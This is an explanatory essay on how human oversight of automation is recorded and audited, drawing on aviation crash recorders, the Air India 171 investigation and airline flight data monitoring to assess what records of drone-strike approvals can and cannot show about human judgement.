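# Civilian precedents for recording and auditing human oversight of automation, and their limits for weapons

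## What a record of human oversight has to show

Human oversight means that a person supervises an automated system and can understand, correct or stop it. Pilots oversee autopilots, test drivers oversee self-driving cars, and traders oversee programs that send orders to an exchange. Companies and regulators in these fields keep records that someone can later use to work out how the supervision went. Armed forces now use software that picks out targets for a person to approve, and they need similar records because someone may have to establish after an attack whether a person was really in charge of it.

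In an invented case, an armed drone circles over a road at dusk. Its software detects a pickup truck, labels it a rocket launcher with a score of 0.87, and shows an operator a cropped image above two buttons, approve and reject. A 20-second timer starts. The operator presses approve with 11 seconds left, and the drone fires. A month later, a reviewer opens the file on this engagement (one use of a weapon against one target or group of targets, from nomination to effect) and finds a single line with a time, an operator's login, a target number and the word "approved".

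The reviewer can learn from that line only that the software registered a button press under that login. It doesn't show whether the operator looked at the truck, whether the image was sharp enough to tell rockets from a load of pipes, or what the drone would have done when the timer reached zero.

The 20-second figure is invented, but it illustrates a real time pressure. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that US Central Command reportedly relied on targeting software in the war against Iran to give senior commanders in minutes what used to take hours or days.

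### Human control over weapons

Human control over weapons means that people are involved in decisions to use force to the extent that law, policy or ethics requires. The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" to the centre of the debate from 2013. In *What Makes Human Control Over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini draw on the arguments for human control to identify three roles for the person. The first is to catch a malfunction before it kills civilians. The second is to answer for an unlawful attack, since commanders, programmers and manufacturers could otherwise each plead that they had played only a small part. The third is to make the decision to kill, which on this view belongs to a moral agent and therefore not to a machine.

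The demand has wide support, but no treaty backs it. Midway through the November 2026 review conference of the UN convention on conventional weapons, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 governments in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The conference ended without a mandate to negotiate them, which JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes to American and Russian opposition. Days later, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross told the Security Council that no weapon should take the fighting beyond human control (ICRC, 2026).

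Governments also disagree about what control consists of. The Dutch government has argued that commanders exercise it when they plan an attack, even if the weapon then finds its own targets. Amoroso and Tamburrini object that this fails for unplanned targets, and that civilians may enter the area after the planning. They rank five levels of control, from a person picking the target and starting the attack down to the machine doing both without further human involvement. The truck is at the middle level, where a program selects the target and a person must approve it. Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept that level only as an internationally agreed exception, for example against targets that planners had already chosen, or in places without civilians, such as the open sea.

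Even this middle level covers very different behavior. Article 36's well-known example of control in name only is a person who presses a fire button because a computer indicated they should. The operator in the drone case may have done that, or may have examined the truck and agreed with the software. Almost any definition of human control a reviewer might use depends on facts that the single line leaves out.

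### Recording, monitoring and auditing

Recording means storing data as events happen. Monitoring means that a person or program routinely reads the data, live or soon afterwards, to catch trouble early. Auditing means that someone who took no part in the events later examines the stored data and judges it against a standard. An organisation can easily record data without monitoring or auditing it.

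For weapons, the choice between live monitoring and later audits decides what is politically possible. In *Verification Is Possible* (2024), Jürgen Altmann, a physicist who works on arms control, rules out live monitoring by outsiders because it would intrude on operations and could leak useful information to the enemy. He prefers that each force record its own attacks and let an international body audit a selection after a delay of months, but probably not much more than a year. He and Mark Gubrud proposed the idea in 2013 in *Working Paper #2* of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). They reasoned that inspectors cannot realistically prove that a weapon's software lacks an autonomous mode, and that a force could load a different version once the inspectors had left. Inspectors can, however, check whether a person controlled a particular past attack.

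Altmann's list of contents is a useful first draft of an engagement record, meaning the stored data from which an engagement can later be reconstructed. It includes:

- the video and other data on the operator's screen;
- a camera view of the console with the operator's hands on the controls;
- the commands that the operator received and issued, from just before the selection of the target until just after the order to engage;
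- the identities of the responsible operator and commander;
- a separate record aboard the weapon, with the time of each launch or shot.

To prevent later doctoring, the force would also compute a hash of each file, a short code that changes if a single bit of the file changes and that nobody can use to reconstruct the contents. Inspectors would collect the hashes early and the files much later, then recompute the hashes and compare them. A match proves the force has handed over the file it originally stored, but not that the file had not been falsified before the force stored it. Altmann says the possibilities for cheating still need systematic study.

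This would be much better than the single line, and it might be enough for a treaty that bans attacks with no human command. But hands on a console show that a person gave the command, which the reviewer of the truck already had some reason to believe. It is harder to show what went into the command.

### The four questions

A reviewer of any such record, civilian or military, needs answers to four questions:

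1. What did the machine do?
2. What did the person do?
3. What was the person shown, and what could the person have done?
4. Did the person exercise judgement?

In the drone case, the record of the machine's part includes the sensor data, the software version, the label and score, the threshold at which the software nominates a target, and the moment of launch. The reviewer would also want the candidates the software passed over, because if the screen displayed only one of nine vehicles on the road, the software had done most of the selecting before the operator began.

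The person's part includes the press, nine seconds after the image appeared, and anything else the operator did in those nine seconds, such as zooming in, calling up a second camera or speaking to a commander. If the operator did none of these, that is also worth knowing, provided the system would have logged them.

To answer the third question, the record has to preserve what the operator's screen showed, as the drone's raw video may include things the operator never saw. A reviewer who can pause the full-resolution recording may notice children in the back of the truck who were outside the cropped image. That would be a serious problem with the software, but it would be unfair to blame the operator for missing them. The record also has to show what options the operator had, including whether they could stop the timer and whether reject worked. If the drone would have fired at zero anyway,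 approving the strike was hardly a decision. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that operators need information they can understand, along with the machine's reasons for its recommendation. A copy of the screen would at least let a reviewer check whether the operator got either.

No instrument measures judgement. Roughly, an operator exercised judgement if they weighed what was on the screen and would have pressed reject if it had shown something sufficiently different. No recording can show the second condition, because it concerns an event that never happened. The reviewer has to infer it from the answers to the other three questions.

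A record is much better evidence that judgement was absent than that it took place. If the operator pressed approve before the image had loaded, the record all but proves that there was no judgement about this truck. Waiting nine seconds and opening a second camera would show only that judgement was possible, and perhaps likely. Eye tracking would strengthen the evidence of judgement a little by showing where the operator was looking, but people can look at a thing without thinking about it.

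A reviewer who asks operators why they followed a machine's advice may not learn whether they used their own judgment, because people who go along with a machine tend to have reasons ready. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical dilemmas, no participant with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly. Those who complied gave their own reasons, for instance that fewer people would die. They may well have been right about their motives, but someone who had merely deferred could give the same explanation, and an operator facing an inquiry has a strong incentive to do so.

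### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is the main reason to treat a recorded approval as weak evidence of judgement. Researchers, unlike a reviewer, can measure it by deliberately introducing errors into the machine's output and seeing who notices.

In 2025, Kahn and her co-authors gave an aircraft identification task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings, wing tips and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After answering, most received advice that the experimenters attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and they could keep their answer or change it. The advice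 was wrong in a random share of rounds.

The error analysis used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched their answers to follow it an estimated 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1), compared with 18.2% for the public (15.0 to 21.3). The paper also gives rates of 3.9% and 9.0%, but those are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including the ones where the AI was right.

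This is fairly good news about cadets, although it is hard to say how much of it is due to military training, since the cadets also knew more about AI and did better in the practice rounds, and the two surveys were three years apart. It is less good news about approval logs, because the experimenters could detect deference only by having each participant's own answer from before the advice. The drone's log has no such entry, so it looks the same whether the operator would have picked out the truck unaided or deferred to the software.

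Deference can also be reasonable. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the experimenters described the adviser as thoroughly tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. Because it is sensible to rely more on a better-tested system, a reviewer also needs to know what the operator had heard about the system's reliability. That information would normally be in training files, not in the engagement record.

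Other experiments have found far more deference. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, put 135 people through simulated drone strikes. Participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, marked as enemy or civilian, and then had to recall how one of them had been marked. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases and their decision about whether to kill in 61.9%, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. The most likely explanation for the difference between the two studies is that the West Point participants could check the advice, while Holbrook and colleagues deliberately left theirs with only a doubtful memory. If so, reviewers of the truck case need to ask whether an operator could have verified the target from that image in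 20 seconds, and the record can help them answer.

Expertise reduces automation bias, but by very different amounts in different studies. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave up a correct estimate for wrong AI advice in only 38 of 560 assisted assessments, about 7%. Time pressure did not change that rate but made the errors larger. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the evidence for automation bias weakest where experts did something close to their real work.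 Design also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a trial in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer of an AI's errors when correcting took extra effort. A console that required one press to approve but a typed explanation to reject would discourage operators from rejecting in the same way.

Because these rates differ so much, a reviewer cannot apply a standard discount to an approval. Even if nobody had measured any bias, an approval would be weak evidence of careful review. Suppose that 95 of every 100 nominations are sound. A careful operator approves those 95, and an operator who always presses approve approves all 100. A reviewer who initially thinks the two types equally likely should, after seeing one approval, lower the chance that this operator is careful from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 1), or about 49%.

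Long runs are more informative. The careful operator has about a 0.6% chance (0.95^100) of approving 100 nominations in a row, so an unbroken run of that length should worry a reviewer. But the calculation requires knowing how many nominations were bad, and somebody has to establish that independently of the operator's button presses. Judging the operator this way also gets harder as the software improves, because bad nominations become rare. People may also check least under these conditions. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with erratic ones.

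Civilian fields have faced versions of this problem for years, with machines in everyday use and ordinary supervisors, and have published many of the results. Some of their records led to safer practice, while others measured the wrong thing or gave companies a figure that made them look good. Aviation has the longest experience, beginning with the recorders that investigators recover from wreckage.

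## Crash recorders on aircraft

Airliners carry two crash-protected recorders. The flight data recorder stores aircraft parameters such as speed, altitude and the positions of the controls, and the cockpit voice recorder stores sound. On the Boeing 787, one unit does both jobs. The recorders cover the end of a flight in more detail than any other source. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s 2026 rule *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* calls them the only means of accounting for an aircraft's movements and its crew's actions, which slightly overstates their role because investigators also learn from wreckage, radar and airport cameras.

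### What the recorders store

A flight data recorder stores readings from many sensors and switches at fixed intervals, and investigators later plot them against time. Section 121.344 of the US aviation regulations, which applies to airlines, lists 91 parameters, and an appendix sets the range, accuracy and sampling interval for each. Airliners built since August 2002 have to record at least the first 88, and older ones fewer. The recorder samples vertical acceleration eight times a second because it can change very quickly, but samples the outside temperature only once every two seconds.

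Some of these parameters show how the crew and the automation worked together:

| Recorded item | Usual interval | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot engagement; modes of the automatic flight controls and autothrottle | 1 second | Which system was flying the aircraft, and in what mode |
| Selected altitude, speed, heading and vertical speed | 1 second | The targets set for the automation |
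| Positions of the control column, wheel and pedals | 0.25 to 0.5 seconds | Steering inputs |
| Positions of the thrust levers | 1 second | Commanded engine power |
| Master warning; stall, ground proximity and collision warnings | 1 second | Which alerts were active, and when |
| Format of the cockpit displays | 4 seconds | Which kind of page each screen was showing |

Suppose an airliner gets dangerously slow on its approach to a runway. The recorded data might show that the autothrottle was in a mode that doesn't hold speed, the selected speed was 137 knots, the thrust levers stayed at idle for 40 seconds, and the stall warning came on at the end. From these data, an investigator could work out almost second by second what the machine did and how the crew responded, but not whether the pilots believed the autothrottle was holding their speed.

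Even the crew's physical actions can be ambiguous. On many airliners the autopilot moves the control column, so the column's position doesn't tell an investigator whether a pilot was pushing it. The list also includes the force on the controls, which helps to distinguish the pilot's input from the autopilot's. The display entry is even less informative, because it shows, for example, that a screen was in its navigation format but doesn't preserve the picture. It therefore records much less than the copy of the operator's screen that Altmann wants in a record of an attack.

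The voice recorder fills some of these gaps. It stores radio calls and sound from the cockpit microphones, one of which is usually on the overhead panel between the pilots. Investigators can hear warnings, the landing gear moving and the clicks of switches, and they can estimate engine speed from the noise. They can also hear the pilots state their intentions, divide up tasks and describe what they think the aircraft is doing. If a pilot in the slow approach had remarked that the autothrottle was controlling the speed, investigators would have had the one fact they could not get from the recorded parameters. Pilots routinely call out changes and check each other's actions, so the recording often contains some of their reasoning. A microphone beside the imaginary drone operator's console would have added very little, because the operator worked in silence.

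### Surviving the crash

Manufacturers put the memory inside an armoured, insulated module, usually near the tail, which tends to suffer less in a crash. The usual test standard is ED-112A, from the European aviation standards body EUROCAE. The module has to withstand:

- a shock of 3,400 times the force of gravity, lasting 6.5 milliseconds;
- a 227-kilogram weight with a steel pin at its tip, dropped from about 3 metres;
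- a fire at 1,100°C for an hour, and separately 260°C for ten hours;
- the pressure of seawater at a depth of 6,000 metres.

The long, cooler fire test matters because wreckage can smoulder for hours, and heat that slowly passes through the insulation can ruin a memory chip that survived the flames. None of the tests simulates a warhead exploding next to the recorder, as it would on an expendable weapon.

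In the United States, the recorders normally go to a laboratory of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates accidents. The FAA can get voice data through the NTSB, and takes the recorder when it runs an investigation without the board. The FAA later returns the device to the owner or operator, or to the insurer if a crash damaged it. Federal law bars the NTSB from releasing cockpit audio to the public, but the board publishes the relevant parts of a written transcript. Airlines also copy flight data from ordinary flights to look for hazards, so crews are used to someone reading it, but they are far more protective of the audio.

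### From 2 hours to 25

A voice recorder starts when the aircraft powers up and runs until the power goes off or someone turns it off. When the memory is full, it records over the oldest audio. The first mandatory recorders, in 1966, kept the last 30 minutes, and the US minimum later rose to two hours.

A two-hour recording is usually plenty for a crash, because the crash cuts the power and stops the recorder from overwriting it. It works badly for a near miss, because the aircraft keeps flying and the evidence is lost unless somebody realises in time that it matters.

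In July 2017 an Air Canada Airbus A320 was cleared to land on a runway at San Francisco but lined up with the parallel taxiway instead. It descended to 100 feet and passed over one waiting aircraft, then a second, before it began to climb away. By the time Air Canada's officials understood how serious the incident was, the cockpit voice recorder had recorded over the audio from the approach. The NTSB could still establish what the aircraft had done and identify several serious safety problems, but the FAA recounts that it had no direct evidence of how the crew made decisions, how they coordinated, or what they thought they were looking at.

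The NTSB recommended 25-hour cockpit voice recorders in October 2018, in a report that listed 14 events between 2003 and 2018 in which recorders had overwritten the relevant sound. By January 2024 it had counted at least 14 more. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, had already adopted a 25-hour standard in 2016 for commercial aircraft over 27,000 kilograms built from 2021, and the European Union has a similar requirement. Flight data recorders had kept 25 hours of data for decades.

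In May 2024, the US Congress passed a law requiring 25-hour cockpit voice recorders on airliners built from 16 May 2025. The FAA's final rule of 2 February 2026 added this requirement to its regulations and extended it to smaller aircraft that already need a voice recorder, with deadlines in 2027 and 2029. The rule covers only new aircraft, but the 2024 law also requires airlines to fit the recorders to their existing aircraft by 16 May 2030. *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*, an FAA notice to operators from August 2026, confirms that the agency can enforce the retrofit requirement without another rule.

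Cost explains some of the delay in replacing old recorders. On a new aircraft, a 25-hour recorder costs at most about $5,200 more than a two-hour one. The FAA estimated that replacing the recorders on all 23,273 existing aircraft that carry them would cost around $582 million for the equipment alone, but the NTSB and the recorder manufacturer L3Harris argued that its aircraft count was far too high.

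An engagement record has to be kept for longer than it takes someone to notice a problem. A pilot who nearly lands on a taxiway may report it within hours, but an allegation that a strike killed civilians can take weeks to reach the force that carried it out. By then, a 25-hour loop would have recorded over the strike.

### The pilots' objection

Thirty-seven comments on the FAA's proposal, including those from the main American pilots' unions, raised privacy concerns. Some commenters feared leaks. Others thought that crews would speak less freely because an employer might misunderstand a remark, and that this could cause accidents. Several pointed out that a longer recording would include earlier flights unrelated to the event under investigation. The Independent Pilots Association added that some countries use the recordings in criminal cases, contrary to ICAO's rules on accident investigation.

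The FAA answered that its regulations forbid it to use the recordings, whatever their length, to fine pilots or act against their licences, and that nobody had reported the agency misusing one. It concluded that the value to investigators outweighed the privacy concerns.

This answers the fear of the FAA well, but many of the pilots were worried about their employers and the courts. The agency conceded that once it returns a recorder, it has no authority over what the owner does with the contents, and it told pilots to raise their concerns with the airlines. It also didn't respond directly to the argument that pilots would censor themselves, which is probably the most important one for anyone designing a record of human oversight. Much of a voice recording's value comes from people thinking aloud. If they stop, the recorder captures more hours of less useful evidence, and the crew may coordinate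 less well.

### Cockpit video

The NTSB first asked the FAA in 2000 to require crash-protected cameras in airliner cockpits, and asked again in 2015. The FAA has not required them. A camera could show what the instruments displayed and which pilot operated which control, including actions that nobody mentioned aloud. After the Air India crash in 2025, Willie Walsh, then head of the airlines' trade association IATA, said video might well have helped the investigators.

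Pilots' unions reply that existing recorders give investigators enough information, and that cockpit video would invade pilots' privacy and eventually leak. The fear of leaks is reasonable, since video of a crew's last moments would attract far more interest than a transcript. The American ban on releasing cockpit audio also covers video, and India's rules prohibit disclosing airborne image recordings. But the FAA's concession about returned recorders shows that such rules can offer limited protection when they bind only the investigators.

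The claim that existing recorders are enough is true of many accidents, but not of those where the cause depends on who touched a control. A camera would help most with two of the four questions, what the person did and what the person was shown, and less with the question of judgement. Altmann's console camera would mean asking weapons operators to accept video recording, which airline pilots have resisted for a quarter of a century.

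### Air India 171

On 12 June 2025 an Air India Boeing 787 bound for London crashed seconds after taking off from Ahmedabad, killing 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) published a preliminary report a month later. According to OPB's *Preliminary report says fuel switches were cut off* (2025), the aircraft was properly configured and lifted off normally, but about three seconds later the switches controlling the fuel supply to both engines went to the cutoff position.

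STAT Times' *AAIB report finds fuel supply cut off after Air India 787 liftoff* quotes the investigators' timeline, in Universal Time:

| Time | Recorded event |
|---|---|
| 08:08:42 | The aircraft reaches 180 knots. Immediately afterwards, both fuel switches go from RUN to CUTOFF, one second apart, and the engines begin to slow. |
| 08:08:47 | Both engines are below idle speed. An emergency turbine driven by the airflow begins to supply hydraulic power. |
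| 08:08:52 | The switch for engine 1 returns to RUN. |
| 08:08:54 | The air inlet of the auxiliary power unit begins to open, as its automatic start sequence would cause it to. |
| 08:08:56 | The switch for engine 2 returns to RUN. |
| 08:09:11 | The recording stops. |

The data are a very good record of what the machine did. They show the engines losing power as the fuel stopped, the emergency systems starting up, and both engines relighting once the switches were back at RUN. Engine 1 had begun to recover, but engine 2 kept losing speed. Investigators found both thrust levers near idle in the wreckage, which might have suggested that a pilot had pulled back the power, but the data show the levers at takeoff thrust until the impact.

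It is only partly clear what the pilots did. The recorder stored the positions of the switches but not what moved them, and the investigators used the neutral verb "transitioned" to describe the change. In the voice recording, one pilot asks the other why he cut off the fuel, and the other answers that he did not. The preliminary report doesn't identify the speakers. The exchange is good evidence that at least one pilot noticed the cutoff and attributed it to the other, but it doesn't establish who or what moved the switches.

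The one-second gap is also approximate. The US appendix specifies that recorders sample engine parameters once a second, and lists the fuel cutoff lever among those to include where capacity permits. If the 787 sampled its switches at that rate, a recorded gap of one second could mean a true gap of anywhere from almost zero to almost two seconds. Inferring how the switches moved from this gap therefore requires knowing the sampling interval.

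Mechanical evidence might narrow the possibilities, because each fuel switch has a lock that should prevent accidental movement. In 2018 the FAA warned that some Boeing 737s had been delivered with switches of a similar design whose locks were disengaged. It did not consider this an unsafe condition and only recommended inspections. Air India told investigators it had not carried them out. The crashed aircraft's records contained no reported defect in the fuel switches since 2023.

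In July 2026, the Indian government told parliament that a detailed examination of a fuel switch and its lock had found no abnormality. This finding was probably not about the crashed aircraft, although IANS's *No defect found in fuel control switch of Air India plane* (2026) and Xinhua's *Indian gov't says no defects found in fuel switch* (2026) both reported it that way. The New Indian Express' *Govt says Boeing found no fault in Dreamliner fuel switch* (2026) traces the tests to a different flight, in February 2026, after which a pilot reported a defective switch. India's aviation regulator then ordered the manufacturer to examine the mechanism, and even IANS describes the tests as airworthiness checks ordered after February. The result is mildly reassuring about the design, but it is little evidence about the lock on the aircraft that crashed, and the complete thrust control module was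 still being inspected at the time.

The published data cover only part of what the pilots were shown and could have done. Returning a switch to RUN in flight starts an automatic relight, so a remedy existed, and both engines responded to it. But the switch for engine 1 returned to RUN about ten seconds after the cutoff, with 19 seconds of recording left, and the switch for engine 2 returned with only 15 seconds left. The published timeline doesn't list the warnings or display pages the pilots saw during those ten seconds, although a modern recorder stores at least some of that information.

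The data can't show whether a pilot moved the switches or, if one did, whether the act was deliberate, so they can't be used to assess the pilots' judgement. The AAIB has told India's Supreme Court that it transcribed the voice recording and carried out a psychological autopsy, a study of a dead person's state of mind based on records and interviews (Mohanty, *'Ahmedabad Air India crash probe in final stages'*, 2026). The bureau's search for evidence outside the recorders does not imply a finding about either pilot. Its preliminary report drew no conclusions and assigned no blame, and in June 2026 the bureau repeated that the report was never meant to do either (Deccan Chronicle, *AAIB Issues Interim Statement On Ahmedabad Plane Crash Probe*, 2026).

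The final report was still not public on 18 November 2026, when the government's lawyer told the court that the investigation was almost over and asked for another two to three weeks. The case concerns who may check the investigators' work. The captain's father and a safety organisation want the court to supervise an independent inquiry, and argue that nobody can trust the result without independent access to the voice recording. The AAIB replies that Indian law absolutely prohibits public disclosure of the audio, as Yadav describes in *Air India crash report likely in Oct*, and does not allow a parallel investigation. According to The Pioneer's *Draft final probe report in Ahmedabad plane crash to be ready* (2026), the bureau also says it may not share the recording with an outside committee. International rules let the countries where the aircraft was designed and built send representatives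 to take part in the investigation, but the families have no such right.

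## Airline programmes that monitor routine flights

In flight data monitoring, an airline routinely analyses data from ordinary flights, rather than waiting for a crash, to find hazards such as a runway that its crews often approach too fast. The practice is voluntary in the United States, where it is called Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA), and compulsory in Britain. The Civil Aviation Authority's guidance, *GM1 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring*, applies the requirement to every aircraft within the scope of the rule, so an airline can't choose which of them to monitor.

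A team that monitors routine flights has data from thousands of them, nearly all uneventful, so it can count how often crews do a particular thing, whereas crash investigators usually have only one flight to explain. Anyone reviewing human control over weapons would also want data on ordinary approvals, as well as on the one that led to a complaint.

### The monitoring cycle

The FAA's Advisory Circular 120-82, *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), is the standard American description of the process, and the FAA still lists it as active guidance.

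The cycle begins when the airline downloads flight data from the aircraft. Many aircraft have a quick access recorder, which lacks the armour of a crash recorder but can store more than 2,000 parameters, often at higher sampling rates. Depending on the airline, a mechanic removes the recorder's memory card every 3 to 20 days, or the aircraft transmits the data wirelessly.

Software then converts the raw data into speeds, heights and switch positions, and hides anything that would identify the crew. An analyst checks the results, because a faulty sensor or an outdated description of the data's layout can make the software flag events that never happened.

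Next, the software searches each flight's recorded data for exceedances, which are moments when a flight parameter passes a preset limit, and grades them by severity. In the FAA's example, a bank of 45 degrees is an event and a bank of 60 degrees is a more serious one. The airline might only add the first to its statistics but ask the crew about the second.

A monitoring team of airline staff and pilots' representatives reviews the events. Some exceedances are real but harmless. For example, a crew that lines up with one runway and then sidesteps to a parallel one deviates far from the first runway's guidance beam.

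If the data don't explain an event and the team wants to talk to the crew, it needs the agreement of the gatekeeper, the only person who can link monitoring data to a named crew. The gatekeeper is typically a working captain chosen by the pilots' union, and normally calls the crew personally. In the FAA's model plan, the airline has seven business days after receiving the data to finish its first review. It then permanently removes the identifying details, so that even the gatekeeper can no longer find out who was flying.

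The team also looks for trends, which the FAA considers more useful for finding root causes than studying one flight closely. AVweb's *FOQA* notes, for example, that the published approach procedure may need changing if one flight in five descends too steeply on the same approach. Some measurements, such as the fastest descent below 2,000 feet, cover every flight, so the team can see crews drifting towards a limit before many of them pass it.

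Finally, the airline acts on its findings, usually by changing its training or procedures, and keeps monitoring to confirm that the remedy worked. In Britain, the CAA's *AMC1 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring* includes this last check.

### A worked example: the unstable approach

An approach is unstable if the aircraft nears the runway too high, too fast, out of line or not set up to land. Airlines measure this in different ways, so Data4Safety, a European programme that pools aviation data, wrote a common definition. Data4Safety's *Guidance for Identifying Unstable Approach with Flight Data* (2022) has 12 criteria, which the programme tested on about 1.4 million flights by eight aircraft models. The software applies them from 1,000 feet above the runway downwards. These are five of them:

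| Criterion | First limit | Second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Speed too low | 5 knots below reference speed for 3 seconds | 10 knots below for 3 seconds |
| Speed too high | 20 knots above reference speed for 3 seconds | 35 knots above for 3 seconds |
| Descent too fast | 1,200 feet per minute for 5 seconds | 1,500 feet per minute for 3 seconds |
| Off the runway centreline (above 500 feet only) | 1 dot on the pilots' deviation scale for 5 seconds | 1.5 dots for 5 seconds |
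| Thrust too low | Below the 1st percentile for that aircraft and engine for 10 seconds | None |

The reference speed is the landing speed for the aircraft's weight and flap setting.

Severity depends on which limit the aircraft passes and at what height. Above 500 feet, passing the first limit is level 1 and passing the second is level 2A. Below 500 feet, these become levels 2B and 3. A criterion with only one limit, such as low thrust, gets the higher level for its height. An approach counts as unstable if it triggers at least three different criteria at level 1 or 2A, or one at level 2B or 3.

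The imaginary slow approach from the discussion of crash recorders, in which the autothrottle wasn't holding speed, could also end with the crew recovering. In this version, the reference speed is 132 knots, and the thrust levers stay at idle from 900 feet to 600 feet, about 25 seconds at a normal rate of descent. Ten seconds at idle triggers the low-thrust criterion at level 2A. At 700 feet the speed falls below 127 knots and stays there for more than three seconds, which adds a level 1. At 600 feet a pilot notices and pushes the levers forward, but the engines take several seconds to respond.

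If the speed is back above 127 knots by 520 feet, the approach has triggered two criteria above 500 feet and doesn't count as unstable. If the speed recovers only at 450 feet, it has also been too low for more than three seconds below 500 feet, which is level 2B, so the approach counts as unstable.

Both crews failed to notice the falling speed for the same length of time. The definition classifies them differently because one was closer to the ground when the speed recovered. Height is a reasonable measure of danger, but it doesn't show how well each crew supervised the autothrottle.

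Data4Safety's experts needed some trial and error to set the limits. When they tried a descent limit of 1,000 feet per minute for three seconds, they got many false alarms. On approaches to runways without an instrument landing system, the recorded deviation from the beam can be random. The programme doesn't present its definition as the only valid one, and encourages airlines to try other limits.

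The thrust limit has a different weakness, because it comes from the fleet's own data. If crews generally flew with too little thrust, the limit would be lower too, so an airline that recalculated it every year could miss a change across the whole fleet.

### Before and after a training change

Suppose an airline finds 640 unstable approaches in 20,000, or 32 per 1,000. It then trains its crews to call out the speed and the autothrottle mode at 1,000 feet. In the next 20,000 approaches it finds 500 unstable ones, or 25 per 1,000. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is about 3.7 to 10.3 per 1,000, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

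Other things may still have changed, such as the weather. An analyst of business-jet data quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation said that unstable approaches were 20 times more likely in visual conditions than in instrument conditions. Rates in the same data were also higher in summer. An airline that compared a summer before the training with a winter after it could easily credit the training with an improvement due to the season. The FAA warns that changing the definition of an event halfway through would also spoil the comparison.

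A better design trains some crews first and compares them with the rest over the same months. Suppose each group flies 20,000 approaches in each period:

| Unstable approaches per 1,000 | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crews trained first | 32 | 25 | -7 |
| Crews not yet trained | 31 | 28 | -3 |

The untrained crews also improved, so the best estimate of the training's effect falls from 7 per 1,000 to 4. The 95% interval is now about -0.7 to 8.7, so even data from 80,000 approaches are not enough to rule out that the training had no effect. A small airline is unlikely to be able to answer such a question with its own data alone.

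### What the data show about supervision

A loss of speed that the crew does not notice is easy to detect afterwards from its effects. The FAA's model plan lists about 60 events, including low approach speed, low power on approach and activation of the stick shaker, which warns of a stall. None of them concerns the mode of the autopilot or autothrottle, so an airline that used only this list could detect a slow approach but not the mode that explains it.

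An airline could add its own events, since modern recorders store the modes and selected targets. One event might flag flights where the autothrottle isn't holding speed, the aircraft is more than 5 knots below its selected speed, and nobody has moved the thrust levers for eight seconds. Another might flag crews who are unusually late to engage the mode that follows the landing beam. The airline could also measure the delay between the speed dropping below its target and the first movement of the levers. Over thousands of flights, this would show whether crews were getting slower to correct the automation, which is about as close as flight data can get to measuring supervision.

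But the length of a delay doesn't show whether a pilot was paying attention. One pilot may notice at once that the speed is falling but wait, expecting a gust to pass. Another may be looking elsewhere but react quickly because a colleague speaks up. Monitoring programmes use digital flight data and not cockpit sound, so they can't distinguish these cases. The gatekeeper can ask the pilots, but only about flights the software has flagged, and pilots may misremember what they were paying attention to.

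The larger gap is in the flights with no events. If the automation flies a normal approach, the data look the same whether the pilots checked every mode change or hardly looked at the instruments. Poor supervision shows up only in the small share of cases where something else also went wrong, just as the drone operator's careless approvals look the same as careful ones when the nominations are sound.

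An event's name can also imply more than the data support. One event in the FAA's plan, the "ATC go around", is an abandoned landing in which no other event occurred. The plan treats this as a sign that air traffic control ordered the crew to climb away. That will often be right, but if a crew saw a vehicle on the runway and decided on its own to climb away, the landing would get the same label. The airline's statistics would then attribute the crew's good judgement to a controller.

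### The bargain with pilots

Few pilots would welcome an employer or regulator going through every flight for mistakes. The FAA began a trial monitoring programme with volunteer airlines in 1995, and the airlines and pilots' unions later told it that they wouldn't continue unless regulations restricted its use of the data in enforcement. In 2000 Congress ordered the agency to propose those restrictions. The proposal ruled out punishment but would have allowed the FAA to use the data for "remedial" enforcement. Industry groups objected strongly, and the agency dropped that part from its final rule, *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001).

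Under section 13.401 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the FAA may not use data from an approved programme in an enforcement action against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. In return, the airline must follow an FAA-approved plan, give the agency summary statistics and tell it about corrective action. If the airline fails to fix a hazard shown in its own data, the FAA can withdraw approval, and data collected afterwards are not protected.

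The rule protects only the data, so the FAA can still act on a violation that an inspector sees on board. The agency also said it would use the summary statistics to decide where to send inspectors. This seems a fair compromise, since the agency still needs independent evidence to punish anyone.

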